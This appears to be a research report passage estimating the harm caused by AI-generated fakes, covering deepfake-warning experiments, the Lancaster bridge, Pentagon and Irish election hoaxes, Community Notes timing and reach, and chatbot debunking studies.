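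That result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Before the second rating, the instructions asked participants to judge the headlines by the information they had just received, so the 2.13 partly measures whether they had read and remembered the tags. Nobody rated the headlines without having seen them earlier, so we can't calculate a residual share. A week later, the researchers tested whether participants remembered which headlines were false, not whether they believed them. A false story about an animal accuses no one, so the experiment could not have detected the kind of damage that Pelosi and Buma suffered.

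### Doubt about genuine videos

Warnings can also appear on real videos. In the second experiment on the bribe video, Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants the real confession with the same warnings.

| Real video | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video | Rating of whether the video was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2.18 | 89.7% | 0.33 |
| General warning | 1.49 | 82.1% | −0.18 |
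| Specific warning, wrongly applied | 1.29 | 65.8% | 0.97 |

Wrongly labeling a genuine confession as fake reduced its effect by 0.89 points out of 2.47, or about 36%. A politician caught on camera can exploit this by saying that the video is a deepfake, and some people will believe it. Lawyers and political scientists call this opportunity the "liar's dividend". The wrong label did not clearly have the same effect with the burger video. It lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession from 2.00 to 1.56, but the drop was not statistically significant, nor did the label make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake.

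Hameleers and Marquart tested something closer to the politician's denial. They showed people an authentic political video and labelled it misinformation or disinformation. The label made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later, even when the label had come after a delay. The effect of a false denial can therefore persist, as that of a false accusation can. Calling the video disinformation was less convincing than calling it misinformation, and neither label changed people's views on the policy discussed in the video.

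The general warning was the kind that governments and schools issue to everyone. It did not make participants more likely to think that a video was a deepfake, whether the video was real or not, but it lowered guilt ratings for both videos, by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 for the genuine confession. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend avoiding general warnings altogether.

Their numbers allow a rough check of that advice. If losing a point of justified belief does as much harm as removing a point of false belief does good, the warning does more harm than good once people see more than about two genuine confessions for every fake one (1.41 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 2). Most people presumably see far more genuine videos than that. The threshold is uncertain because the groups were small and the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance. A general warning also had much less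 effect on readers of AI-written text, so the harm it does may depend on the medium.

Learning that one has just been fooled can also spread doubt, and both simple counts of exposure can miss the resulting harm. In *After Deception*, an experiment with 951 people in Germany, participants heard or watched a real or a fake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. When the researchers revealed that an item was fake, the credibility of media fell among the people who had received it, whatever the format, but not among those who had received a real one. Spearing and colleagues found a milder spillover, in which people who had seen the deepfake warning about the video also thought the voiceover about the witness was less reliable.

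## Harm done before the correction: a railway bridge, a stock market and an election

Participants in an experiment can only form an opinion before they see a correction, but people who come across a fake elsewhere can stop a train, sell shares or stay away from a polling station. News reports about three fakes, all probably made with AI, give enough times and numbers to reconstruct what people did before they learned the facts.

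### The bridge in Lancaster

At 23:23 on 3 December 2025, an earthquake of magnitude 3.3 shook homes in north-west England. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you? residents ask in village* (2025), some people feared an accident at the nearby Heysham nuclear power station. The police had no reports of injuries or damage.

Somebody then posted a picture in which part of Carlisle Bridge, a nineteenth-century railway bridge in Lancaster, had collapsed. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30, a little over an hour after the earthquake. It immediately stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. The bridge was intact, and the line had fully reopened by about 02:00. The stoppage delayed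 32 passenger and freight services, some of them as far away as Scotland.

The damage was modest. Tony Miles, a railway expert, told the BBC that few passengers were likely to have been affected, because the trains running at that hour are mainly freight and sleepers. Sleepers can make up lost time because they normally travel slowly to let people rest. If the 32 trains arrived evenly during the stoppage and each waited until the end, the average wait was 45 minutes and the trains lost about 24 hours in total. If the picture had appeared at eight in the morning, it would have delayed commuters, and Miles noted that a late train can make someone miss a medical appointment, a flight or a funeral.

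A member of the House of Lords asked what the government would do to stop AI images from causing rail suspensions again. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister, Lord Hendy, said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. In such cases, staff warn drivers, halt traffic and send someone to look, while colleagues check drivers' reports, CCTV and sensors on the structure.

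On this account, nobody at Network Rail had to believe the picture to stop the trains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controllers thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was real, and that a train running onto a broken bridge would be 100,000 times as bad as a 90-minute stoppage. The expected loss from letting trains run would be 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 stoppages, against one stoppage for certain. Stopping the trains would be the right choice whenever the chance of real damage exceeded 1 in 100,000. People usually have to believe a falsehood before they act on it, but a small chance that it is true can be enough when the possible harm is much greater than the harm from taking precautions.

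Neither simple count of exposure measures this harm. The uncorrected-exposure count would be zero if everyone who saw the picture later learned the truth. The all-exposure count would rise with the number of viewers, but the same number of trains would be late whether 500 people saw the picture or five million.

The picture's origin remains unverified, as the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) notes, and AI is only the suspected tool. If the hoaxer did use AI, the edit required little capability. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) notes that anyone can now upload a photo of a bridge and ask an AI tool to make it look as if it is falling down. Even a model that failed every task in Anthropic's simulated campaigns could make such an edit.

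The AI's contribution is harder to judge, because a false phone call would have set off the same procedure. But a fake picture can reach the railway through people who pass it on in good faith, while a caller has to lie to the railway directly.

### The explosion at the Pentagon

On Monday 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show smoke rising near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Defense Department, spread on Twitter (now X). The timings come from several news reports:

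| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:06 | A large Twitter account, @DeltaOne, shares the claim. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is up 0.02% on the day. |
| 10:09 | The index is down 0.15%. |
| 10:10 | The market is down 0.26%. |
| Just before 10:30 | The local fire department tweets that there has been no explosion. |

The 10:09 figure comes from Punching Up's *A fake burning Pentagon shows AI's potential to render truth a flaming* (2023), and the 10:10 figure comes from The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. The news agency AFP, in The New Arab's *Fake image Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), puts the lowest point at 0.29% below Friday's close and says the market recovered after a few minutes. Kertscher writes in *Fake photo used in claim* that local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes.

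The fire department's tweet took twenty minutes, which is very fast for an official correction but was still too slow to matter much. Prices fell in about four minutes. If they did recover within a few minutes, most of the recovery also came before the tweet, presumably because traders looked for a second report of an attack on the Pentagon and found none.

The picture may not have caused all of the dip. Snopes (2023) says only that it "may have" done so, and share prices often move by a quarter of a percent for no obvious reason. But the timing fits, and so do the brief rises in bonds and gold, which investors buy when they are afraid. The Associated Press noted those rises in Dogwood's *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (2023).

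The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so a fall of 0.29% took about $100 billion off their value on paper. That figure is a poor measure of harm, because investors who did not trade between 10:06 and 10:15 lost nothing. People who sold during the dip lost money, including any whose automatic orders sold for them. A pension fund that sold $10 million of shares at the bottom got about $30,000 less than it would have a few minutes earlier. The buyer paid that much less, and the denial did not reverse the trade.

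The gains and losses nearly cancel out across everyone, but the British fact-checkers' definition counts harm by person. By that definition, the fund suffered a verifiable injury, and the buyer's luck does not make up for it. The question becomes more serious if the maker of the fake is also the buyer. Oxley's *How AI hoaxes could move markets* connects this with Lancaster, arguing that people think of disinformation as long political campaigns when a single picture can be enough. None of the reports on the Pentagon picture suggests that its maker traded on it.

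### A candidate who had not withdrawn

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. On the Tuesday evening before, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An imitation of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate leading the polls, had withdrawn. An imitation of Connolly confirmed it, and a fake correspondent added that the election was cancelled and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

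Reports disagree about when the video appeared and when Meta acted. RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* says the video circulated while Connolly was taking part in the last television debate, but Culloty (2025), in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*, says it appeared afterwards. The Electoral Commission noticed it that evening and asked the platforms for an urgent review through channels agreed in advance. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) says the video stayed up for almost 12 hours before Meta, which owns Facebook, took the account down on Wednesday, but RTÉ dated the removal to Tuesday.

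A copy of the video on YouTube was labeled as synthetic, but the Facebook version had no label, according to ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025). YouTube removed its copy on Wednesday. X left the video up and said it would label the posts as manipulated media.

Connolly's denial came on Wednesday afternoon, according to an Irish Times report in the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake AI video depicting Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race removed by Meta* (2025). Someone who watched the video on Tuesday night would have waited well over half a day for the correction, unless they checked for themselves. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, found the clip so realistic that he checked RTÉ's website and other news sites to see whether they were reporting it.

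The size of the audience is less certain than the timing. The Irish Times counted almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* gives more than 160,000 views on Facebook alone. The Irish Post's *Catherine Connolly targeted with fake AI video announcing end to campaign* gives nearly 200,000 for several videos combined, which may explain part of the gap. View counts can also overstate the number of people reached, since one person can watch a clip several times. Some commenters thought the video was real and others called it a fake.

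Connolly won with about 63% of the valid votes to Humphreys's 29%, a lead of nearly half a million votes. Even if all 160,000 views had come from different Connolly supporters who then stayed at home, she would still have won.

### Why the result cannot show how many votes moved

The landslide shows that the video did not decide the election, but not whether it lost Connolly 5,000 votes, lost her none, or gained her some out of sympathy. Finding that out would require the result of the same election without the video. No forecast is precise enough to stand in for that result, since another 5,000 votes would have raised Connolly's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

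The last Irish Times poll before the video had Connolly on 38%, Humphreys on 20% and Jim Gavin, who had stopped campaigning but was still on the ballot paper, on 5%. Connolly therefore had 38 ÷ 63, or about 60%, of those who named one of the three. Her final share was three points higher. That gap isn't good evidence that the fake helped her, because polls often miss by three points and 18% of respondents were undecided.

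Turnout doesn't settle it either. It was 45.8%, up 1.9 points on the previous presidential election, according to International IDEA. But a campaign had also urged people to spoil their ballots, and a record 213,738 votes were invalid. Anyone trying to find a few thousand missing voters would have to separate them from people who stayed away or protested because of that campaign, Gavin's exit or dislike of the candidates.

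A survey that followed the same people through the campaign comes closer to what is needed. The Electoral Commission's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) describes one with 1,312 respondents and three rounds of questions. The second round ran from 17 to 23 October, so some people answered before the video appeared and others after it. But few respondents are likely to have seen it. About 3.6 million people were on the register, so 30,000 viewers would be 0.8% of them, or about 11 respondents. Even 160,000 viewers would be only about 58 respondents. With so few, the survey could not reliably detect an effect on votes unless it was enormous.

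The survey also asked 387 non-voters for their reasons. The most common was being away from home (24%), and the fifth was work commitments (9%). Believing that the election had been cancelled was not among the top five, which is mildly reassuring, but the top five would also exclude a reason that only 5% gave or one that the survey did not offer.

The same caution applies when a candidate loses. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio spread in which Michal Šimečka, a party leader, seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, and many people worried that the clips had cost him votes, but the loss alone doesn't show that they did.

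A stronger reason to think that the Irish fake moved few votes is its timing. Polling stations opened at seven on Friday morning, at least 36 hours after Connolly's denial. Few people in Ireland can vote by post, so nearly everyone who believed the video on Tuesday night could not vote until after it had been exposed as fake. If the same video had appeared at eight on Friday evening, two hours before the polls closed, and stayed up for the same 12 hours, viewers who had not yet voted would have made their decision long before Facebook removed it.

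### Speed, finality and the value of a faster denial

Comparing the three cases shows how little the correction delay means by itself.

| | Lancaster bridge | Pentagon picture | Connolly video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until someone established or announced the facts | About 90 minutes | About 20 minutes | More than half a day |
| Earliest moment anyone could do the harmful act | At once | At once | Friday, 7 a.m. |
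| Can the act be undone? | Partly, since some trains make up time | No, though a seller can buy back at the new price | No |
| How many people had to act? | One control room | Enough traders to move prices | One to lose a vote, hundreds of thousands to change the winner |

The Connolly video probably did the least measurable damage, although it took by far the longest to correct, while the Pentagon picture moved stock prices despite being corrected the fastest.

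How much a faster correction helps therefore varies from case to case. In Lancaster, the harm ended when the inspection did, so every minute saved in checking the bridge would have saved a minute of delay for each waiting train. This is why the minister's list of cameras, sensors and drivers' reports matters more than any campaign to make the public sceptical. After the Pentagon picture, a denial in ten minutes instead of twenty would have changed almost nothing, because the sellers had already sold. For the Connolly video, a correction on Wednesday afternoon was about as good as one on Wednesday morning, but one on Friday afternoon would have been disastrously late.

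How soon the facts can be checked depends on what the fake is about. An engineer can inspect a bridge, and the Pentagon is in a city full of witnesses. Connolly could say "I am absolutely still a candidate", and nobody was better placed to know. A fake recording of a private conversation is harder to check because only the people it accuses can deny it. Removal is usually slower than any of these checks. During the Irish campaign, Meta took about eight hours on average to respond to items that monitors reported, according to O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*. Corrections shown on the platforms can take even longer.

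Some acts prompted by a falsehood are also easier to reverse than others. People who buy bottled water can keep it or may be able to return it, and people who sell shares can buy them back at a cost. A voter who stays at home on election day cannot vote afterwards. An estimate of harm should include all the harm from an irreversible act taken before the correction, however complete the correction is. For other acts, it should include only the cost of reversing them.

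### When one person is enough

Most of the harms so far add up. Twice as many worried residents buy roughly twice as much water, and a few who act don't matter much. Other harms need only one person. Suppose the water video makes 100,000 people believe that the company is poisoning their children, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking the spokesperson before the correction arrives. For any one believer, this chance is negligible. For all of them together it isn't:

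chance that one particular believer does not act = 1 − 1/100,000 = 0.99999

chance that none of the 100,000 acts = 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37

chance that at least one acts = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or 63%

The expected number of attacks is one, with a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

| Believers | Chance that each acts before the correction | Expected acts | Chance that at least one acts |
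|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The second row shows the result if the company answers in half the time and that halves each person's chance of acting. The probability of an attack falls from 63% to 39%, a real reduction but less than half. When the expected number of acts is ten, halving it to five leaves an attack almost certain. A quick denial does most to prevent a single catastrophic act when the hoax is small or the act is very rare.

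If all 100,000 believers see the company's text at eleven, the count of uncorrected exposures is zero, even though there is a 63% chance that somebody has already been hurt.

The calculation assumes that people act independently, and they may not. For example, an attack might be possible only if some local figure calls for one. If there is an even chance of such a call, and it raises each believer's chance of attacking to 1 in 50,000, the expected number of attacks is still one, but the chance of at least one drops to half of 86%, or 43%. Copying has a similar effect because it concentrates the same expected number of attacks in fewer of the possible outcomes.

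The larger problem is the 1 in 100,000 rate, which is an assumption. Nobody has measured it, and experiments of the usual size could not. Google DeepMind's persuasion studies had 10,101 participants. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something drastic, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them did, and the researchers would reasonably report no such behaviour. Yet the probability in the table rises from 10% to near certainty as the assumed rate rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

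The chance per person is much higher for milder acts. Reporting a damaged bridge is easy and public-spirited, so perhaps one in a hundred people who saw the Lancaster picture would do it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 300 viewers reports it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. One report to the right control room can stop a railway line, so a hoax like this can do harm without a mass audience.

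## Whom the correction reaches: Community Notes and chatbot debunking

In Lancaster, the facts had to reach one control room, but on a social network they have to reach each viewer separately. The best-measured attempt at this is Community Notes, which lets users of X correct posts. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers can work out how late each correction came and estimate how many people had already seen the post.

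### How a note gets onto a post

Contributors propose notes of up to 280 characters, and other contributors rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful, so one political camp should not be able to get a note displayed on its own.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the calculation. X's main scoring model breaks each rating into parts:

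predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Every hour, X finds the values that best fit about 1.5 million people's ratings of about 3 million notes. The viewpoint values come from who has tended to agree with whom, since X does not ask raters for their politics, and they line up closely with left and right (Li and Bakker 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the support and the helpfulness score stays low. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint value close enough to the middle, and it must pass some smaller checks.

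The model also treats every new note as if about nine people had already given it zero support. This stops a note from appearing because three friends of the writer liked it. With *k* real ratings,

helpfulness = average support × *k* ÷ (*k* + 9)

where average support measures how much better the ratings are than the model would expect from those raters. A good note therefore needs a crowd, and a slightly less good one needs a much bigger crowd.

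| Average support per rating | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

In late 2025, X added another scoring model that can approve notes with fewer ratings, but only after the main model has evaluated them.

The delay builds up in stages. Somebody has to notice the post, find out the truth and write a note. Enough raters from both sides then have to see the note, and X holds an approved note for another 30 to 60 minutes before showing it. Many notes are never shown. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undisplayed notes that fell short only on the main model's helpfulness score. About a third of them had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

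Laprevotte replayed X's records with a looser rule for displaying notes, which accepts a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already displayed. Combined with X's own choices, the rule would have displayed 39.2% more notes, but the notes X displayed anyway would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. It would also have made cheating easier. Five established accounts working together could have pushed through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%.

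### How long notes take, and how many posts get one

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues measured how long Community Notes took to appear on English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and the mean was 61.4 hours because some notes appeared many days after the post. On average, a post that got a note received half of its reposts from the first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

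Newer figures are similar. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. *Fact-check?* measures from a later point, when a user first asks Grok whether a post is true. In January and February 2026, the median displayed note came 7.3 hours after that question, and 82.7% came within a day. Only 5.7% were already displayed when the user asked.

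The share of posts that get a note depends on which posts one counts. X displayed 10.1% of all proposed notes in the data of Chuai and colleagues and 10.7% of those written between November 2025 and August 2026. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) counted posts instead and found that 16.9% of those with a proposed note displayed one, while Laprevotte cites another estimate of 9%. *Fact-check?* covers 29,294 posts that at least one user had questioned, of which 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% displayed one. Many of those posts were accurate and needed no note, so the 7.0% given earlier for posts that Grok judged false is the fairer figure.

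None of these is the share of all misleading posts that get a note. Slaughter and colleagues explain that measuring it would require access to every post on X and a reliable way to identify the misleading ones.

Community Notes contributors do not always write notes on the posts with the most views. In *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) found that posts on which users had requested a note averaged about 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for posts on which contributors had written one. Showing the requests to experienced contributors led them to write notes sooner.

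A displayed note can also disappear, because people keep rating it. Of the 43,782 displayed notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2% later disappeared. A reader who saw such a note received the correction, but someone who looked a day later might have found the post without it.

### What a note does to later sharing

Slaughter and colleagues recorded the engagement of 40,078 posts every five minutes in spring 2023. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that got a note with a weighted group of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The weights make the group's views, likes, replies and reposts match those of the noted post until its note appeared. The difference in engagement after that is the estimated effect of the note.

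| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The changes over a post's whole life are much smaller because most of the activity came before the note. Views also fell much less than reposts. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the visibility of a post with a note, so people keep seeing the post, but fewer of those who see it repost it.

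Chuai and colleagues matched each post that displayed a note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how reposting changed. They estimated that notes cut later reposts by 62.0%, a larger effect than Slaughter and colleagues found. Much of the difference is explained by the periods studied. Chuai and colleagues' estimates grew from about 25% in the system's first month to 70.5% in its twenty-first, and ranged from 45.6% to 55.2% in the four months that Slaughter and colleagues covered.

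Findings conflict more sharply on the total effect of notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the same researchers later found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation. Both results can be true. If notes cut lifetime reposts by 11.6% on one in six posts with a proposed note, the reduction across all such posts is about 2%, or somewhat more because noted posts tend to be popular. A study of the whole platform could easily miss an effect that small.

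The details are fairly encouraging for AI fakes. Notes cut later reposts by 50.7% on posts with a single image and 45.6% on posts with a single video, compared with 37.9% on text posts, and the largest effects were associated with notes that flagged altered media. But on posts that were already two days old, notes were associated with a 13.6% rise in later views, perhaps because they drew attention to posts people had stopped looking at.

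Notes also affect whether users delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that users deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of posts without one. Deleting a post stops its spread but also removes the note, so early viewers who return find neither. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in users' misleading posts after a correction.

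### The people who had already seen the post

Like an account ban, a cut in later sharing helps only people who have not yet seen the falsehood. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues let us estimate how many already had. The average noted post would have had about 2.89 million views without its note. The note prevented 159,592 of them, which was 13.5% of the views still to come, so about 1.18 million views were still to come (159,592 ÷ 0.135).

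| Views of the average noted post | Number | Share of the 2.89 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the note appeared | 1.71 million | 59% |
| After it appeared, with the note underneath | 1.02 million | 35% |
| Prevented by the note | 0.16 million | 6% |

Of the 2.73 million actual views, 63% came before the note. If every view were a different person and everyone who came later read the note, the correction reach would be 37%. The true figure is higher to the extent that early viewers return to the post or hear about the note, and lower to the extent that later viewers scroll past without reading it. Later viewers see the note together with the claim, so for them it works as a label, and it works as a debunking only for early viewers who come back.

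Faster notes help more, but the difference is smaller than one might think. The next table divides the notes into quarters by how soon they appeared. The last column follows from the other two. For example, if a note halves later reposts but cuts the total by only a quarter, half of the expected reposts must have happened before the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Share of expected reposts made before the note |
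|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 72% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 89% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

A note within 12 hours is fast compared with a professional fact-check, which typically comes days after a rumour has peaked. But among the quarter of posts that received notes fastest, the average post had about 1,350 reposts before its note and 680 after, so about two thirds of the reposts came before the correction.

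The note itself causes part of that imbalance, because without it there would have been about as many reposts after the time it appeared as before. The more a note deters sharing, the fewer people see the post after the note appears, and the lower the note's reach looks. A harm estimate therefore has to subtract the prevented views from the audience before calculating what share of the remaining viewers saw the correction.

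These figures cover only posts that got a note. In *Fact-check?*, posts with a displayed note received 5.3% of the likes on all posts that users had questioned. If likes are proportional to views and the 37% still holds, about 2% of views of the questioned posts came with a note (0.053 × 0.37). The share for false posts is probably higher, because Grok judged about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be accurate, and accurate posts seldom need a note. The calculation also mixes data from 2023 and 2026, and X has since sped up its scoring and begun copying notes onto other posts with the same image or video. Even if the share for false posts were five times as high, it would be about 10%, far below the 90% in the water case.

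A falsehood can also spread to another platform without its note. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky for 340 written claims that had been corrected on X. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 posts. Of these posts, 47.8% went up after X already had an applicable note, but Bluesky users didn't see it.

### What AI-written notes have changed

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes on X, though people's ratings still determine which ones appear. The largest of these AI writers belongs to the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are members of that team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their AI writer produced 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those displayed. The number of notes displayed each day rose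 by 86.0% in the year after AI writers arrived.

Coverage has grown. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written proposals, though it is hard to say how many of those a person would eventually have written a note for. The gain in reach per note looks smaller. The team's writer supplied 52% of displayed notes and received 55% of their views, so its notes averaged roughly 13% more views than everyone else's.

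AI writers depend on people to find the posts. X sends them posts on which users have requested a note or asked something like "is this true?". In the widest of these feeds, the median post was about three hours old when it arrived, although one in ten arrived within nine minutes of being posted. The writer still has to wait for raters to rate the note.

Li and Bakker ran into the same limits when they tested their own AI note writer between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters of all political leanings preferred its 1,614 notes to the human notes on the same posts, but X displayed only 13.07% of them, against 18.02% of the human ones. The AI could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first about two thirds of the time and collected more ratings. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage,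 perhaps because there are fewer authoritative sources to cite on such claims.

Meta began testing its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, using X's open-source algorithm as a starting point. Meta's system is closed to outside researchers, so there are no comparable data. Laprevotte's only figure for it is that Meta published 6% of proposed notes, which comes from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board thought the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. The 6% figure does not show how long the notes took, how many views came first or whether sharing fell afterwards, so an evaluator can't assume that X's figures apply to a hoax on Facebook.

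### Answers within a minute

In *Fact-check?*, Grok answered users on X with a median delay of 59 seconds, and anyone can read its answers. But Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with it and found that its replies rarely reach anyone beyond the person who asked. That person already had doubts, so the replies mostly miss the viewers who most need the correction, those who believed the post and saw no reason to ask.

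Ordinary users also dispute misleading posts quickly. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99% of the misleading posts it studied had a reply disputing them before anyone wrote a note. But a reader has to open the replies and find the right one, and the experiment with short comments on Facebook posts suggests that it may not sway them much. The correction delay should therefore be measured up to when the viewer sees the correction. Measuring it up to the first published correction would suggest that X corrects nearly everything quickly, even though most viewers may never see a correction.

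### Debating believers while events unfold

Unlike a note, a chatbot can also answer a particular person's reasons for believing something. Earlier experiments showed that such conversations weaken belief in long-standing conspiracy theories, for which a chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in the days after an event, when few facts were known.

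Researchers ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. American adults described in their own words what they thought had happened. The analysis covers the 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second whose accounts leaned towards a conspiracy. These participants rated their confidence in their account from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned half of the participants to a conversation of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against the conspiracy. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

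The debunking conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 6.95 points after the Trump shooting and 7.48 after Kirk's death, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.60 and 6.48 points. Participants began at around 64 on the study's belief measures, so the conversation reduced belief by roughly a tenth. The effect was modest, but the conversations took only about seven minutes on average. After the Trump shooting, when facts were scarce, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on arguments for withholding judgement.

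Correcting quickly also introduced errors. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly insisted that he had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations did not change the immediate results much, but a public service that denied a real killing would give people a good reason to distrust the next correction.

The follow-up results are mixed and concern different events. Two months after the Trump shooting, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Participants who received the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no detectable difference to beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan (−0.46 points). It did seem to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.33 points, but that result was no longer significant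 after adjusting for who came back for the follow-up. Neither follow-up measured whether the original belief had returned, so these experiments don't show how much of it remained at a later date.

Costello and colleagues suggest that a debunking conversation may work as prebunking for the next conspiracy theory. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Over a month in 2025, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real, discussed their judgements with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the chatbot's help. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

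Everyone in that study used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. The chatbot's help was also better than people would get in practice, because the researchers had removed 6 of the 55 news items after their system misjudged them. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the conversations taught people to judge news without help.

Reach is the weak point of all these experiments. Costello and colleagues recruited participants through CloudResearch, an online survey panel, and gave them the chatbot to talk to. Even so, 32 people in the first experiment dropped out of the debunking group before the end, compared with 3 in the pets group and none in the group that read the facts. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to talk to an AI about conspiracies is a substantial challenge. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of Americans had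 heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. If one believer in a hundred had talked to the chatbot, and each had become seven points less certain, the average belief among all believers would have fallen by 0.07 points.

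## 112 fact-checked AI fakes in the UK

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 AI fakes for Full Fact and the University of Westminster. Full Fact had exposed all of them in fact-checks published between January 2025 and March 2026, whereas most posts that users question on X never display a note. People saw the fakes tens of millions of times. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which the institute says awards up to £200,000 per project, paid for the study, and the results came out in October 2026.

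A published correction may not undo the harm from a fake. One of the 112 was a fake BBC article claiming that the authorities had arrested the financial expert Martin Lewis for telling people to use a cryptocurrency trading platform. The article encouraged readers to use the platform, and some replies suggested that they intended to. Full Fact exposed the article on 19 December 2025, but that could not return any money already sent. The uncorrected-exposure count is less crude than treating every corrected fake as harmless, but nobody knows how many viewers missed the fact-check for any of the 112.

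### Three questions about each fake

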